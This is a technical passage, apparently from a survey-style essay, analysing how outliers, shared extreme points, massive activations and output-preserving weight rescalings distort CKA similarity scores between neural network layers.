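Two networks can agree perfectly on 9,999 images and still have a CKA near zero. For an image of ordinary length and a participation ratio of 25, the score can fall to about 0.0005.

Davari and colleagues argue that the limit is tiny in practice because the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) dominates the expression. They expect the rest to be small, partly because most networks train with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights and hence activations small. Weight decay doesn't support this expectation, because the formula contains the ratio of two squared lengths, and halving every activation divides both by four, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

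In general, ρ/(1 − ρ) does not determine the limit either. This ratio is 1 when half the inputs move and about 1/n when a single input is left in place, yet the limit averaged over arbitrary choices of inputs is the same in both cases. When S is large, the individual positions mostly cancel in its mean, so a smaller ‖mean of S‖² offsets the larger ratio.

The effect of moving a single point depends on how unusual it was to begin with, as measured by the ratio ‖x̂‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²), which can be anywhere between 0 and n − 1. Suppose 999 of 1,000 inputs have a typical length of 1 and a participation ratio of 25, and the last input lies 32 units away from them, in a direction along which the others don't vary. As that input is moved infinitely far, CKA approaches 0.98, so the score barely reflects the change. This is because the same point is extreme in both representations and dominates both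 Gram matrices, which the next section discusses.

### How far is far enough

A limit as c goes to infinity leaves open whether CKA falls at distances that occur in real networks. We can answer this for a move orthogonal to the data, meaning that v is a direction along which X doesn't vary. Then Xv = 0, the middle term of L vanishes, and

CKA = (1 + tg) / √(1 + 2tg + t²), with t = c² · ρ(1 − ρ)n / ‖K‖_F

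where g is the limit from the theorem. When g is small, the score is roughly 1/√(1 + t²). It stays near 1 while t is well below 1, reaches 0.71 at t = 1, and is down to 0.20 at t = 5. The score therefore falls markedly once c²ρ(1 − ρ)n is comparable to ‖K‖_F.

It helps to measure the distance in typical norms. Let r be the square root of the mean of ‖x‖², so that r is the usual length of an activation vector. Then

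t = (c/r)² · ρ(1 − ρ) · √(participation ratio)

If half the inputs move, ρ(1 − ρ) is 1/4, and with a participation ratio of 25, moving them 0.9 typical norms lowers the score to 0.71. If only one input moves, ρ(1 − ρ) is about 1/n, so the distance needed for the same drop grows with √n. That distance is 14 typical norms with 1,000 inputs and 100 with 50,000.

The next table gives the score for 1,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 25, using the average value of g for arbitrary choices of inputs.

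| Inputs that move | 1 typical norm | 2 norms | 5 norms | 25 norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Moving a single input by 25 typical norms lowers the score from 1 to 0.31 because of the squared weights described in the previous section. If the original total variance is 1, each of the 25 original directions has a variance of 0.04, and the outlier adds a new direction with a variance of 25²/1,000 ≈ 0.62. After squaring, the new direction counts for almost ten times as much as all the old ones together. The Procrustes similarity is still 0.79 at this distance, but it also falls, approaching about 0.03 as the distance goes to infinity.

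A single outlier can lower the CKA score, but only if it is extreme, and it has to be more extreme when there are more inputs. Very large data sets lower the limit in Corollary 3, which makes the result look worse for CKA, but the outlier also has to move farther to get near that limit.

A CKA score of 0.31 can result from moving 500 of the 1,000 inputs by 1.6 typical norms or from moving one of them by 25, and you can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone. Kolling (2023) criticizes similarity measures that average over all inputs for this reason, and proposes pointwise normalized kernel alignment, which gives every input its own similarity score. A simpler check here is to leave out the inputs with the longest activation vectors and compute CKA again, which returns the score to exactly 1 in the single-outlier case.

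### Two cubes in 1,000 dimensions

Davari and colleagues tested their prediction on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points at random from a cube with sides of 1 unit in 1,000 dimensions, and another 10,000 from a similar cube whose centre was 1.1 units away along the first dimension. This left a gap of 0.1 units between the cubes, so a flat boundary could separate them. Then they moved the second cube's points together in a random direction, by distances of up to 50 units, and computed CKA between the original and altered data. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2.

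Group membership accounts for a variance of (1/4) × 1.1² ≈ 0.30 in the original data, and √Σλ² is about 2.7, so the formula gives a limit of 0.30/2.7 ≈ 0.11, consistent with the result above.

Davari and colleagues found it surprising that the score dropped after relatively small moves. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions is close enough to orthogonal for the previous formula to apply. The formula gives a score of about 0.75 after a move of 3.3 units and 0.2 after 11. Whether these moves are small depends on what we compare them with. Eleven units is ten times the original distance between the cubes' centres, but only slightly more than the points' typical norm of 9.1.

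Davari and colleagues point out that the move keeps the cubes separate and leaves every point's position within its own cube unchanged, so the representations are alike in several respects. But the overall arrangement changes a great deal. In the original data, two points are typically 12.91 units apart if they come from the same cube and 12.96 if they come from different cubes, so distance is almost no help in telling which cube a point came from. After a move of 50 units, points from different cubes are about 52 units apart. Cube membership accounts for 0.4% of the variance before the move and 88% after it. A low score is therefore reasonable for comparing the overall geometry, but misleading for checking whether the points within each cube still have the same neighbours.

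### What the RBF kernel does with the same move

The experiment also tested RBF CKA with bandwidths σ of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 times the median distance between points. The score fell below 0.2 at the two wider bandwidths as well, but did not change at the narrowest.

The move doesn't affect the score at the narrow bandwidth, but only because the kernel matrix barely depends on where the points are. With σ at 0.2 times the median distance, the kernel value for two points the median distance apart is exp(−12.5), or about four in a million. Nearly all distances in these cubes are close to the median, so the kernel matrix is almost the identity. It remains so after the move as long as σ stays small compared with the distances inside each cube, and CKA between two identity matrices is 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves, for a family of exponential kernels, that the kernel matrix approaches the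 identity as the bandwidth narrows, and that CKA between the kernel matrix and the original similarity matrix approaches 1 as the bandwidth widens.

Davari and colleagues dismiss the narrow bandwidth as capturing only very local and possibly trivial relationships, and add that Kornblith and colleagues had already found it less informative than wider ones. This criticism is fair for the cubes, where no point has close neighbours. Real data often contain close neighbours, and there a narrow kernel emphasizes local structure, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses σ = 0.2 for this purpose when comparing vision models. Scores with this kernel depended more on the choice of images than linear CKA scores did, so the comparison used up to 30,000 images per data set instead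 of 10,000.

Davari and colleagues have no theorem for nonlinear kernels. They suggest that their theorem for the linear kernel could be extended, because a nonlinear kernel is a dot product in an implicit space. The extension would require finding changes to the activations that act as translations in that space, and they conjecture that an optimizer could learn them.

The cube experiment moved half of the points, and its result for the wider bandwidths does not carry over to single outliers. RBF kernel values always lie between 0 and 1, so moving one input far away can at most reduce its similarity to each of the others to 0, and this changes only one row and one column of the kernel matrix. With many inputs and a bandwidth near the median distance, one distant point should therefore hardly affect RBF CKA. In the linear Gram matrix, by contrast, the outlier's entry grows with c² without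 limit. Davari and colleagues tested single points only with linear CKA.

### Moves that a classifier does not notice

The theorem allows any direction v, so we can choose one that doesn't affect the output of a given linear classifier. With two classes, such a classifier assigns an input x according to whether ⟨w, x⟩ is above or below a threshold, where w is perpendicular to the boundary. If v is orthogonal to w, then ⟨w, x + cv⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ for every c, so each moved point stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. Corollary 4 applies this to two linearly separable groups, one of which moves. The same boundary still separates them with the same margins (the distances from the boundary to the nearest points), but CKA falls to the limit in Theorem 1.

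Davari and colleagues tested this on a trained nine-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, using an architecture from Kornblith and colleagues. They took the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. A support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to make the margins around its boundaries as wide as possible, separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations of all images in one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries, and repeated this for each class. On average, CKA between the original and moved activations quickly dropped to about 0, although one linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly with either set of activations.

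By the theorem, the score can be exactly 0 only if a class's mean coincides with the mean of all the others. If the ten classes had formed tight, equally spaced clusters, moving one of them could not have brought CKA below 0.33. A score near 0 implies that the differences between class means made up only a small part of this layer's variance. In a network with more compact classes, the same test would lower the score less.

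Davari and colleagues also moved a single image, repeating this for ten different images, and CKA again fell to low values. They acknowledge that the distances were relatively large; their plot extends to 5,000 units. According to the formula for t, a single image has to move about 30 times as far as a class of 1,000 to have the same effect, because with 10,000 images ρ(1 − ρ)n is about 1 for one image and 900 for the class.

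Such moves do not always preserve the network's function. A move along v has no effect on anything the network computes afterwards if every weight vector of the next layer is orthogonal to v, as Davari and colleagues point out. The last hidden layer of a classifier often has such directions. With 64 neurons and ten outputs, it has at least 54 independent ones. A layer that feeds into another of the same width has none if the weight matrix between them is invertible, so a large move will change what the next layer receives.

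Moving the points preserves the old classifier's accuracy, but it can change what a new classifier could learn from the layer. After a long move along v, the two groups are far apart in that direction, so a newly trained support vector machine would find a much wider margin than the old one. If the moved inputs were an arbitrary set, a linear probe could now identify them from the layer's activations, even if it could not have done so before.

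Later summaries often omit these conditions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) credits Davari and colleagues with showing that targeted attacks can change CKA arbitrarily while functional behaviour stays the same. The theorem alone shows only that CKA falls towards a limit, and that the network's function stays the same if later layers ignore v. The broader claim depends on a separate experiment, in which Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce chosen CKA heatmaps.

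### Whether trained networks make such moves

Davari and colleagues made all the translations in these experiments by hand. They argue that similar ones can arise naturally, and cite two earlier observations that Corollary 3 is meant to explain. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that a few dominant data points produce the block structure in CKA heatmaps, and Ding and colleagues found that deleting the small components of a representation barely changes CKA.

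The corollary concerns a CKA score that collapses because a point is extreme in one representation and ordinary in the other. It does not predict either of these two results, in which CKA is higher than one might have expected. These effects share a cause, because CKA squares the variances, but Ding and colleagues' result follows from the truncation formula in the previous section and does not require moving any points.

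Some subset translations are probably rare. To move an arbitrary set of images together, a network would need to have learned which images belong to the set. A classifier could more plausibly move a whole class together, because it already learns to tell classes apart.

Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of the problematic transformations are "not necessarily encountered in many applications". They advise caution especially when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced, as with many pretrained models they download. Two networks trained the same way from different seeds are less likely to differ by a large shift in the activations of a few inputs, but checking the lengths of the activation vectors is more reliable than assuming so.

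## How extreme points shared by two layers raise the score

If the same input is extreme in both layers, both Gram matrices gain the same large term, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the layers represent the other inputs. An outlier that is extreme in only one layer lowers CKA instead.

### One outlier in both layers

Take two representations, X and Y, of the same n inputs, with Gram matrices K and L and a CKA of κ. Now move one input far away in both layers, by a distance c in X and d in Y, each time in a direction along which that layer's activations don't vary. As before, let a be the centered list that marks the moved input. The new Gram matrices are

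K + c²·aaᵀ  and  L + d²·aaᵀ

The directions of the two moves have dropped out, so they don't have to correspond. It only matters that the same input moved in both layers. As c and d grow, both matrices become nearly proportional to aaᵀ, and the cosine between them goes to 1.

For finite distances, take t = c²‖a‖² / ‖K‖_F from the previous section. If t is the same in both layers and n is large, then

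CKA ≈ (κ + t²) / (1 + t²)

The outlier therefore divides the score's distance from 1 by 1 + t².

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, both layers have a participation ratio of 25, and their CKA is 0.10. Displacing one input by 25 typical norms in each layer gives t = 25² × 5 / 1,000 ≈ 3.1, which raises CKA to (0.10 + 9.75) / 10.75 ≈ 0.92. If the layers' representations of the other inputs were unrelated (κ = 0), the score would still be 0.91.

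The table compares this case with the one from the previous section, in which the layers are identical apart from an outlier in one of them.

| Displacement of one input, in typical norms | CKA of nearly unrelated layers (0.10), outlier in both | CKA of identical layers (1.00), outlier in one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
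| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

From about 16 typical norms onwards, the nearly unrelated pair scores higher than the pair that agrees on 999 inputs out of 1,000.

A larger data set dilutes the effect of a single outlier. With 50,000 inputs, the same displacement of 25 typical norms would leave the score at 0.10. But adding data doesn't dilute the effect if a fixed fraction of the inputs is extreme and lies in the same direction, which is close to what trained networks produce. Moving 1% of the inputs together by 8 typical norms raises CKA from 0.10 to 0.92 for any large data set.

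### Blocks in the heatmaps of large networks

Nguyen and colleagues found the block structure while comparing residual networks, which are convolutional networks whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. They trained deep, narrow networks of 32 to 164 layers and shallower ones of 14 to 38 layers with up to ten times the usual number of channels. On CIFAR-10, the heatmaps of the small networks showed only the usual checkerboard. In the larger ones, a wide range of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages, formed a square of very high CKA. On CIFAR-100, a block appeared in the deep networks only when they had more than 200 layers.

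When Nguyen and colleagues trained the smaller networks on fewer images, blocks appeared there too. Wide networks without skip connections also had blocks.

They traced the blocks to the first principal component. Inside a block, this component explains most of the variance in each layer, so CKA between two layers reduces to the squared correlation between the inputs' positions on the two layers' first components. A heatmap of these squared correlations looked much like the CKA heatmap, and deleting the first component from every layer nearly removed the block. In networks without a block, the same deletion barely changed the CKA heatmap.

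Every large network had a block, but the blocks of networks trained from different seeds were highly dissimilar, even though layers outside the blocks resembled each other across seeds. This was hard to explain at the time because the dominant component looked like something learned from the data, yet it differed from one network to the next.

### The images behind the blocks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked at where individual test images lie along the first component. In networks with a block, most images had small values, but a few, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant datapoints were the same images throughout the layers of a block. Networks without a block had no such group, and the images with the largest values differed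 from layer to layer.

The dominant images shared simple visual features. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, and in another network that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, they shared a clear pink background or large dark spots. The activation vectors of dominant images were much longer than the median vector and pointed in similar directions.

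To check that the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled the whole frame of an image with the colour of its top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first CIFAR-10 network even more strongly than the photographs with blue backgrounds had, but solid white images did not. The reverse was true in the second network.

When they then left out the dominant images, the 10% that lay farthest along the first component, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. This is stronger evidence than deleting the component, because it changes only the choice of test images and leaves the networks and their activations as they were.

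It takes more than one dominant image to produce these blocks. The HSIC estimator that Nguyen and colleagues used leaves out each image's dot product with itself. Those products form the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where a lone dominant image has its one large entry. Two dominant images that point in the same direction also have a large dot product with each other, which the estimator does count. In one batch of 128 images, a wide network had 14 dominant images and the 164-layer network had two.

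### Why the blocks differ between seeds

This explains the puzzle about seeds. If blue images are extreme in one network and white images in the other, the large terms in the two Gram matrices correspond to different inputs and hardly overlap. Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0.6 on ordinary images, and each sends a different 1% of 1,000 images 8 typical norms away. The score between them falls to about 0.06. Within either network, any two layers that share these outliers score above 0.9, even if they have nothing else in common. So dominant images can make the layers of one network look more alike than they otherwise would, and the layers of two networks less alike.

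The dominant images can also change during training while the heatmap stays nearly the same. Nguyen and colleagues followed a 110-layer network for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set. The first component already explained most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20. But for roughly the first half of training, the set of dominant images kept changing, and the checkpoints' layers inside the block had low similarity scores with those of the final network. In a 164-layer network, one image that was dominant at the end had lost its large activations at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations were also highly dissimilar to the final ones.

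### Other kernels and other training methods

The appearance of a block depends on the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cosine kernel, which ignores the length of the activation vectors, and with RBF kernels whose bandwidths ranged from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance. All of these kernels separated dominant images from the rest, but they did it in different ways:

- With the linear kernel, the dot products among dominant images are so large that they outweigh everything else in the Gram matrix.
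- The cosine kernel gives high similarity within the dominant group and within the ordinary group, and low similarity between the groups.
- With the RBF kernel, a dominant image is dissimilar to every other image, including other dominant ones, because their vectors point the same way but differ greatly in length.

The linear kernel produced the most pronounced blocks. Without the dominant images, no kernel produced a large block, and the heatmaps looked much alike across kernels. A later section covers whether another kernel or estimator is a good remedy.

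Several changes to training weakened the blocks or removed them. The most direct was a penalty on any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance, which eliminated the block without lowering accuracy:

| Training data | Network | Accuracy, standard training (%) | Accuracy, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers | 94.4 | 94.5 |
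| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0 | 75.2 |

Randomly altering the colours of the training images also reduced the blocks, as we'd expect if background colour is what makes an image dominant. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, eliminated them at every size tested. Pretraining on other data and using batches of 16 images instead of 128 helped, though traces of a block remained in the largest networks. (Optimizing a network directly for a different heatmap can remove a block as well.)

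Networks from different seeds also became more similar to one another with the penalty, Shake-Shake or pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about the accuracy gains, because any of these methods may affect a network in ways other than removing its block.

### Whether the layers in a block are redundant

In their first paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a block might indicate redundant layers that could be removed to shrink the network. The idea is still used for language models. For example, *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) computes CKA between the outputs of Transformer layers as part of a method for merging them.

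The discovery of dominant images weakens the CKA evidence for this reading. A score near 1 between two layers in a block means that both map the same few images far away in a common direction. The other 90% or more of the images barely affect the score, and when CKA is computed on them alone, the block disappears. Nguyen and colleagues had also found that the activation functions inside a block switch off about as often as those elsewhere, so each layer still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input.

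But Nguyen and colleagues had evidence for redundancy besides CKA. Linear probe accuracy rose very little from layer to layer inside a block, but steadily in networks without one. They also deleted residual units (the groups of layers that a skip connection bypasses) one at a time, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but lowered it in networks without one. The size of the drop appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was. This evidence holds regardless of which images produce the block. The layers may well be redundant for classification, but showing that requires probes or deletions.

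CKA's high scores for these networks are accurate, because the dominant component explains most of the variance and the layers share it. The solid-colour images confirm that this component responds to a feature of the data. But a high score doesn't mean that the layers agree about most inputs. It is also unclear how much the component matters to the network's decisions. Networks trained with the penalty classify just as well without the component, but a network that has one may still use it.

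### Massive activations in Transformers

Nguyen and colleagues left language models to future work. These models also have extreme points, which are individual tokens (words or word fragments). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the hidden state, the table of activations that one layer passes to the next. In its LLaMA2-7B examples, at most four of the table's roughly 40,000 entries were massive activations, often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. Other language models have them too, and they typically occur at the first token, whatever the text is about.

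According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the feed-forward network of a single layer is mainly responsible for amplifying the first token to hundreds or even thousands of times the size of the others. Later layers pass this vector on almost unchanged. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Mistral-7B, the first token's normalized hidden state has a cosine similarity close to 1 between all layers after that point. Many layers therefore share one outlier, as in the networks with blue or white images.

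Whether centering removes the massive activation depends on what the rows of the table are. Suppose each row is the first token of a different text. In a language model that reads from left to right, later tokens can't affect the first one, so if every text opens with the same marker, all rows are identical and centering reduces them to zero. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports this problem in models that read in both directions. Every text began with the same special token, whose activations were identical before the first layer, and CKA between that layer's input and output was near zero. The score reflected the lack of variation in the input and did not measure how much the layer changed the activations.

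If every token of every text is a row, centering doesn't remove the massive activation, because only some rows have it. With texts of 128 tokens, one row in 128 is an outlier, and all the outliers point in roughly the same direction. If the other tokens have a participation ratio of 25, displacing the outliers by 9 typical norms in both layers raises CKA from 0.10 to 0.92. At 300 typical norms, the score is within one ten-millionth of 1. CKA between a layer that has the massive activation and one that doesn't falls towards the limit from the previous section. A heatmap should therefore show a block that begins abruptly at the layer where the massive activation appears.

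Some studies do use tokens as rows. For example, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) stacks all tokens except padding and computes linear CKA between 11 sites in every layer. Several of these sites come directly after normalization, which evens out the lengths of the token vectors, so the first token should matter less there than in the hidden state.

A common alternative is to average the token vectors of each text and use the averages as rows. If every text has the same number of tokens T and opens with the same marker, the marker's vector b adds b/T to every row, and centering removes it. If the lengths differ, b/T differs too, so the texts spread out along b according to their length alone in every layer with the massive activation. CKA between two such layers can then be high simply because each text has the same length in both.

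*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem. With plain averaging, the cosine similarity between almost any two words, even randomly chosen ones, was about 1.000 because one early token dominated the average. The study then excluded the first position before computing its similarity scores, including CKA. Cosine similarity doesn't involve centering, so this result doesn't show how much CKA would have changed.

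Leaving out one token may not remove all the extreme points. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the opening marker with the token in position 16. The marker still attracted an unusual share of attention in its new position, and so did the token moved to first position. Both the marker and the first position contribute to massive activations. In a speech recognition model built on Llama, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found tokens in the middle of the sequence whose hidden states point in nearly the same direction as the opening marker's. Identifying extreme tokens by the length of their activation vectors is safer than dropping a fixed position.

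### How large the effect is in practice

The effect on CKA depends on how much of the variance the outliers account for, which differs widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance there, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of components. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder concentration. In a sample of 2,048 centered token vectors per model, the single largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17% across models.

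Squaring widens this difference. If the rest of the variance is spread evenly over 25 components, a component with half of the total variance makes up 96% of Σλ² and practically determines the score. A component with 9% of the total variance makes up about 20% of Σλ², so it only shifts the score.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They ran 16 language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaged the tokens of each passage, and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers. They condensed each heatmap into an "effective depth", which works out as 1 divided by the mean of all its cells, including the diagonal. They then repeated the measurement with three controls: using only the second token of each passage, scaling every token to length 1 before averaging, and deleting the first principal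 component from every layer. Converted back into mean CKA, their results for five of the models are:

| Model | Largest ratio of first-token length to that of other tokens | All tokens | Second token only | Tokens scaled to length 1 | First component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
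| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the three models with the largest first-token vectors, every control raises the mean score, for Gemma from 0.44 to at least 0.74. If shared outliers were the main influence, the controls should have lowered it. The scores probably rise because the outliers are stronger in some layers than in others, so many pairs of layers resemble the case where only one layer has an outlier. Averaging the tokens also removes part of the massive activation before CKA is computed. In OLMo-2-7B, whose first-token vector is hardly longer than the others, deleting the first component lowers the score slightly, as expected if the layers share that component.

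The second-token control is the hardest to interpret because it replaces a whole passage with a single early token, which changes much more than just the outlier. Scaling the tokens is a cleaner test. It changes the mean by 0.2 or more in the three models with large first tokens and by very little in OLMo-2-7B.

No published study seems to have computed token-by-token CKA with and without the first token, which is where the formula predicts the largest increase. The near-perfect scores above are therefore unconfirmed predictions, based on the algebra and the measured sizes of massive activations.

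Whether to exclude these tokens or dimensions depends on what they do for the model. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five "rogue dimensions" drove most of the variation in cosine similarity between words in earlier language models, although the models' behaviour did not depend mainly on them. By contrast, *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes outliers as scaling factors that let a model adjust how much attention it allocates in a given context. When that study built an explicit scaling factor into the attention mechanism, the outliers disappeared and training converged better. If this account is right, a massive activation shared by two layers is a working part of the model, and a comparison that excludes the first token leaves it out.

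## Changing the score while keeping the outputs

In the previous sections, we changed a table of activations directly or changed which inputs went into it. Changing a network's weights can also change CKA, even if the network's outputs stay the same. Some weight changes provably leave every output unchanged. Others, including those in the best-known demonstration, keep the outputs only roughly the same, and people disagree about whether that is close enough.

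### Exact changes to a ReLU network

Many networks pass each neuron's value through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives the input 4 through a weight of 0.5 and has a bias of −1. Its value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and with an outgoing weight of 3, the next layer receives 3 × 1 = 3. If we multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the neuron's value becomes 5 × 4 − 10 = 10, but the next layer still receives 0.3 × 10 = 3.

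Because ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z) for any positive s, the network's outputs are identical on every input, apart from rounding errors. But the neuron's column in the representation is now s times as large, and its variance is s² times as large.

Take a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons that all have variance 1, and multiply one of them by s in this way. The weighted sum from the section on high-variance directions gives the CKA between the old layer and the new one:

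CKA = (s² + 99) / (10 · √(s⁴ + 99))

For s = 10 this is 199 / (10√10,099), or about 0.20. The amplified neuron accounts for half of the new layer's total variance but 99% of Σλ².

The table also includes a milder change, in which we multiply half of the neurons by s and divide the other half by s.

| Factor s | CKA, one neuron of 100 multiplied by s | CKA, 50 neurons multiplied and 50 divided by s |
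|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

CKA does not go to 0 in either column. When some neurons dominate the new layer, CKA approaches the square root of the fraction of neurons they make up, which is 0.10 for one neuron in 100 and 0.71 for half of them. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, amplifying one could lower CKA to 0.016. Shrinking a neuron has almost no effect. If we shrink one of the 100 neurons by a factor of a million, CKA is still 0.995.

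Rescaling a neuron affects other measures differently. At s = 10, the normalized Procrustes similarity is 0.77, and CCA stays at 1 because invertible linear maps, including this rescaling, don't change it.

Rescaling can also raise CKA. Suppose two layers of one network each have 100 uncorrelated neurons, and one neuron in the first layer responds to the inputs exactly as one in the second does. The layers are otherwise unrelated, so their CKA is 1/100 = 0.01. If we multiply both of these neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10 to keep the network's outputs the same, CKA rises to 10,000 / 10,099 = 0.99, even though the layers still share only one response out of a hundred.

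Copying neurons has the same effect and doesn't require a ReLU. If we replace a neuron with k identical copies, each with the original's incoming weights and 1/k of its outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input as before. But the neuron's term in the Gram matrix becomes k times as large, as if we had multiplied its activations by √k. A hundred copies of one neuron therefore lower CKA to 0.20, the same score as for s = 10.

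If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are 0, we can also change its incoming weights without changing the network's outputs. Suppose the layer of 100 neurons has a 101st whose activation is always 0 and whose outgoing weights are all 0. If we make it respond to some unrelated feature of the inputs, with an activation variance of 100, CKA with the original layer falls to 100 / (10√10,100), or about 0.10, and it approaches 0 as that variance grows.

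An idle neuron is the simplest example of a direction that the next layer ignores. If the neuron fires only for one group of inputs, it shifts that group's representations along this direction. This is a subset translation, so the limit that Davari and colleagues derived applies.

These changes affect a newly trained linear probe differently. Rescaling or copying neurons doesn't change what the probe can compute, as long as there is no penalty on its weights. But if an idle neuron starts responding to a new feature, the probe may be able to read information that it couldn't read before.

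Davari and colleagues tried a more drastic linear change on their artificial cubes, multiplying the 1,000-dimensional points by a random invertible matrix whose entries had mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear layer could undo this by applying the inverse matrix, so they expected CKA between the original and transformed points to be only slightly below 1. Instead, CKA dropped to 0 even for small values of μ and σ.

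The collapse is mostly another effect of one dominant direction. CKA doesn't depend on overall scale, so the ratio of μ to σ matters but the size of the entries doesn't. A nonzero mean stretches the data greatly along a single direction, (1, 1, …, 1). A short calculation gives a CKA of about 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.06 when μ equals σ, compared with about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 when μ is 0 and no direction dominates. Davari and colleagues still conclude that it may sometimes be desirable for a measure to ignore invertible maps, at least in layers with fewer neurons than inputs, a case Kornblith and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

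### Normalization and residual connections

Most modern networks contain components that restrict these changes. Batch normalization subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of inputs, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. If it comes between the incoming weights and the ReLU, multiplying those weights by 10 does not change the activations after normalization. Multiplying the learned gain and offset by 10 still makes the activations 10 times larger.

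Activations measured *before* batch normalization are even easier to change. The normalization cancels any rescaling of a neuron, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so no later weights need correcting. CKA computed at this point therefore depends partly on scales that have practically no effect on the rest of the network.

Layer normalization is more restrictive because it computes a mean and a standard deviation across all the neurons separately for each input. Amplifying one neuron changes that standard deviation, which changes the normalized values of the other neurons by an amount that varies between inputs. In general, no fixed correction to the next layer's weights can undo this.

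In a residual network, every block adds its output to the same running total. To amplify one channel of that total, we have to amplify it in every block that writes to it and correct for the change in every block that reads from it. In a convolutional residual network, we can do this within one stage, but the channel grows in all of the stage's layers. If the blocks hardly alter that channel, these layers then share a dominant direction, and the heatmap could show a square of high CKA that comes from rescaling alone. The layers inside a block are not on the skip path, so we can still rescale their neurons one at a time.

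Transformers have both restrictions. Their hidden state is a running total, and each block normalizes it before using it. When the normalization divides only by the root mean square, as is common, we can still rotate the whole hidden state or multiply it by one number, provided we adjust the weights to match. But neither change affects CKA. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, prove the special case of reordering the neurons. *SELF* (2025) reorders a model's hidden state in practice, and the model's scores for possible next tokens change by less than 0.0001.

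Tang and colleagues also show that we can reorder the entries of an attention layer's value vectors, which each token passes on to others, without changing the model's outputs if we apply the opposite reordering to the output weights. The same is true if we replace the reordering with any invertible matrix M within an attention head, because M and its inverse cancel. CKA computed on the values can therefore change a great deal while the outputs stay the same. CKA is more often computed on the hidden state, where there is generally no comparable change that preserves the outputs exactly.

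### Training a network towards a chosen heatmap

A training procedure can look for changes that preserve the outputs approximately, and normalization is much less of an obstacle to it. Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer convolutional network that was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, picked a target heatmap, and trained the network for 30 epochs to minimize

distillation loss + λ · Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

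The distillation loss is small when the altered network gives the same outputs as the original. M is the heatmap of the network during training and T is the target. The ln cosh term is close to an ordinary squared error, because ln cosh of a small difference is about half its square. Even at 1, the largest possible difference between two CKA values, ln cosh is 0.43 and half the square is 0.50.

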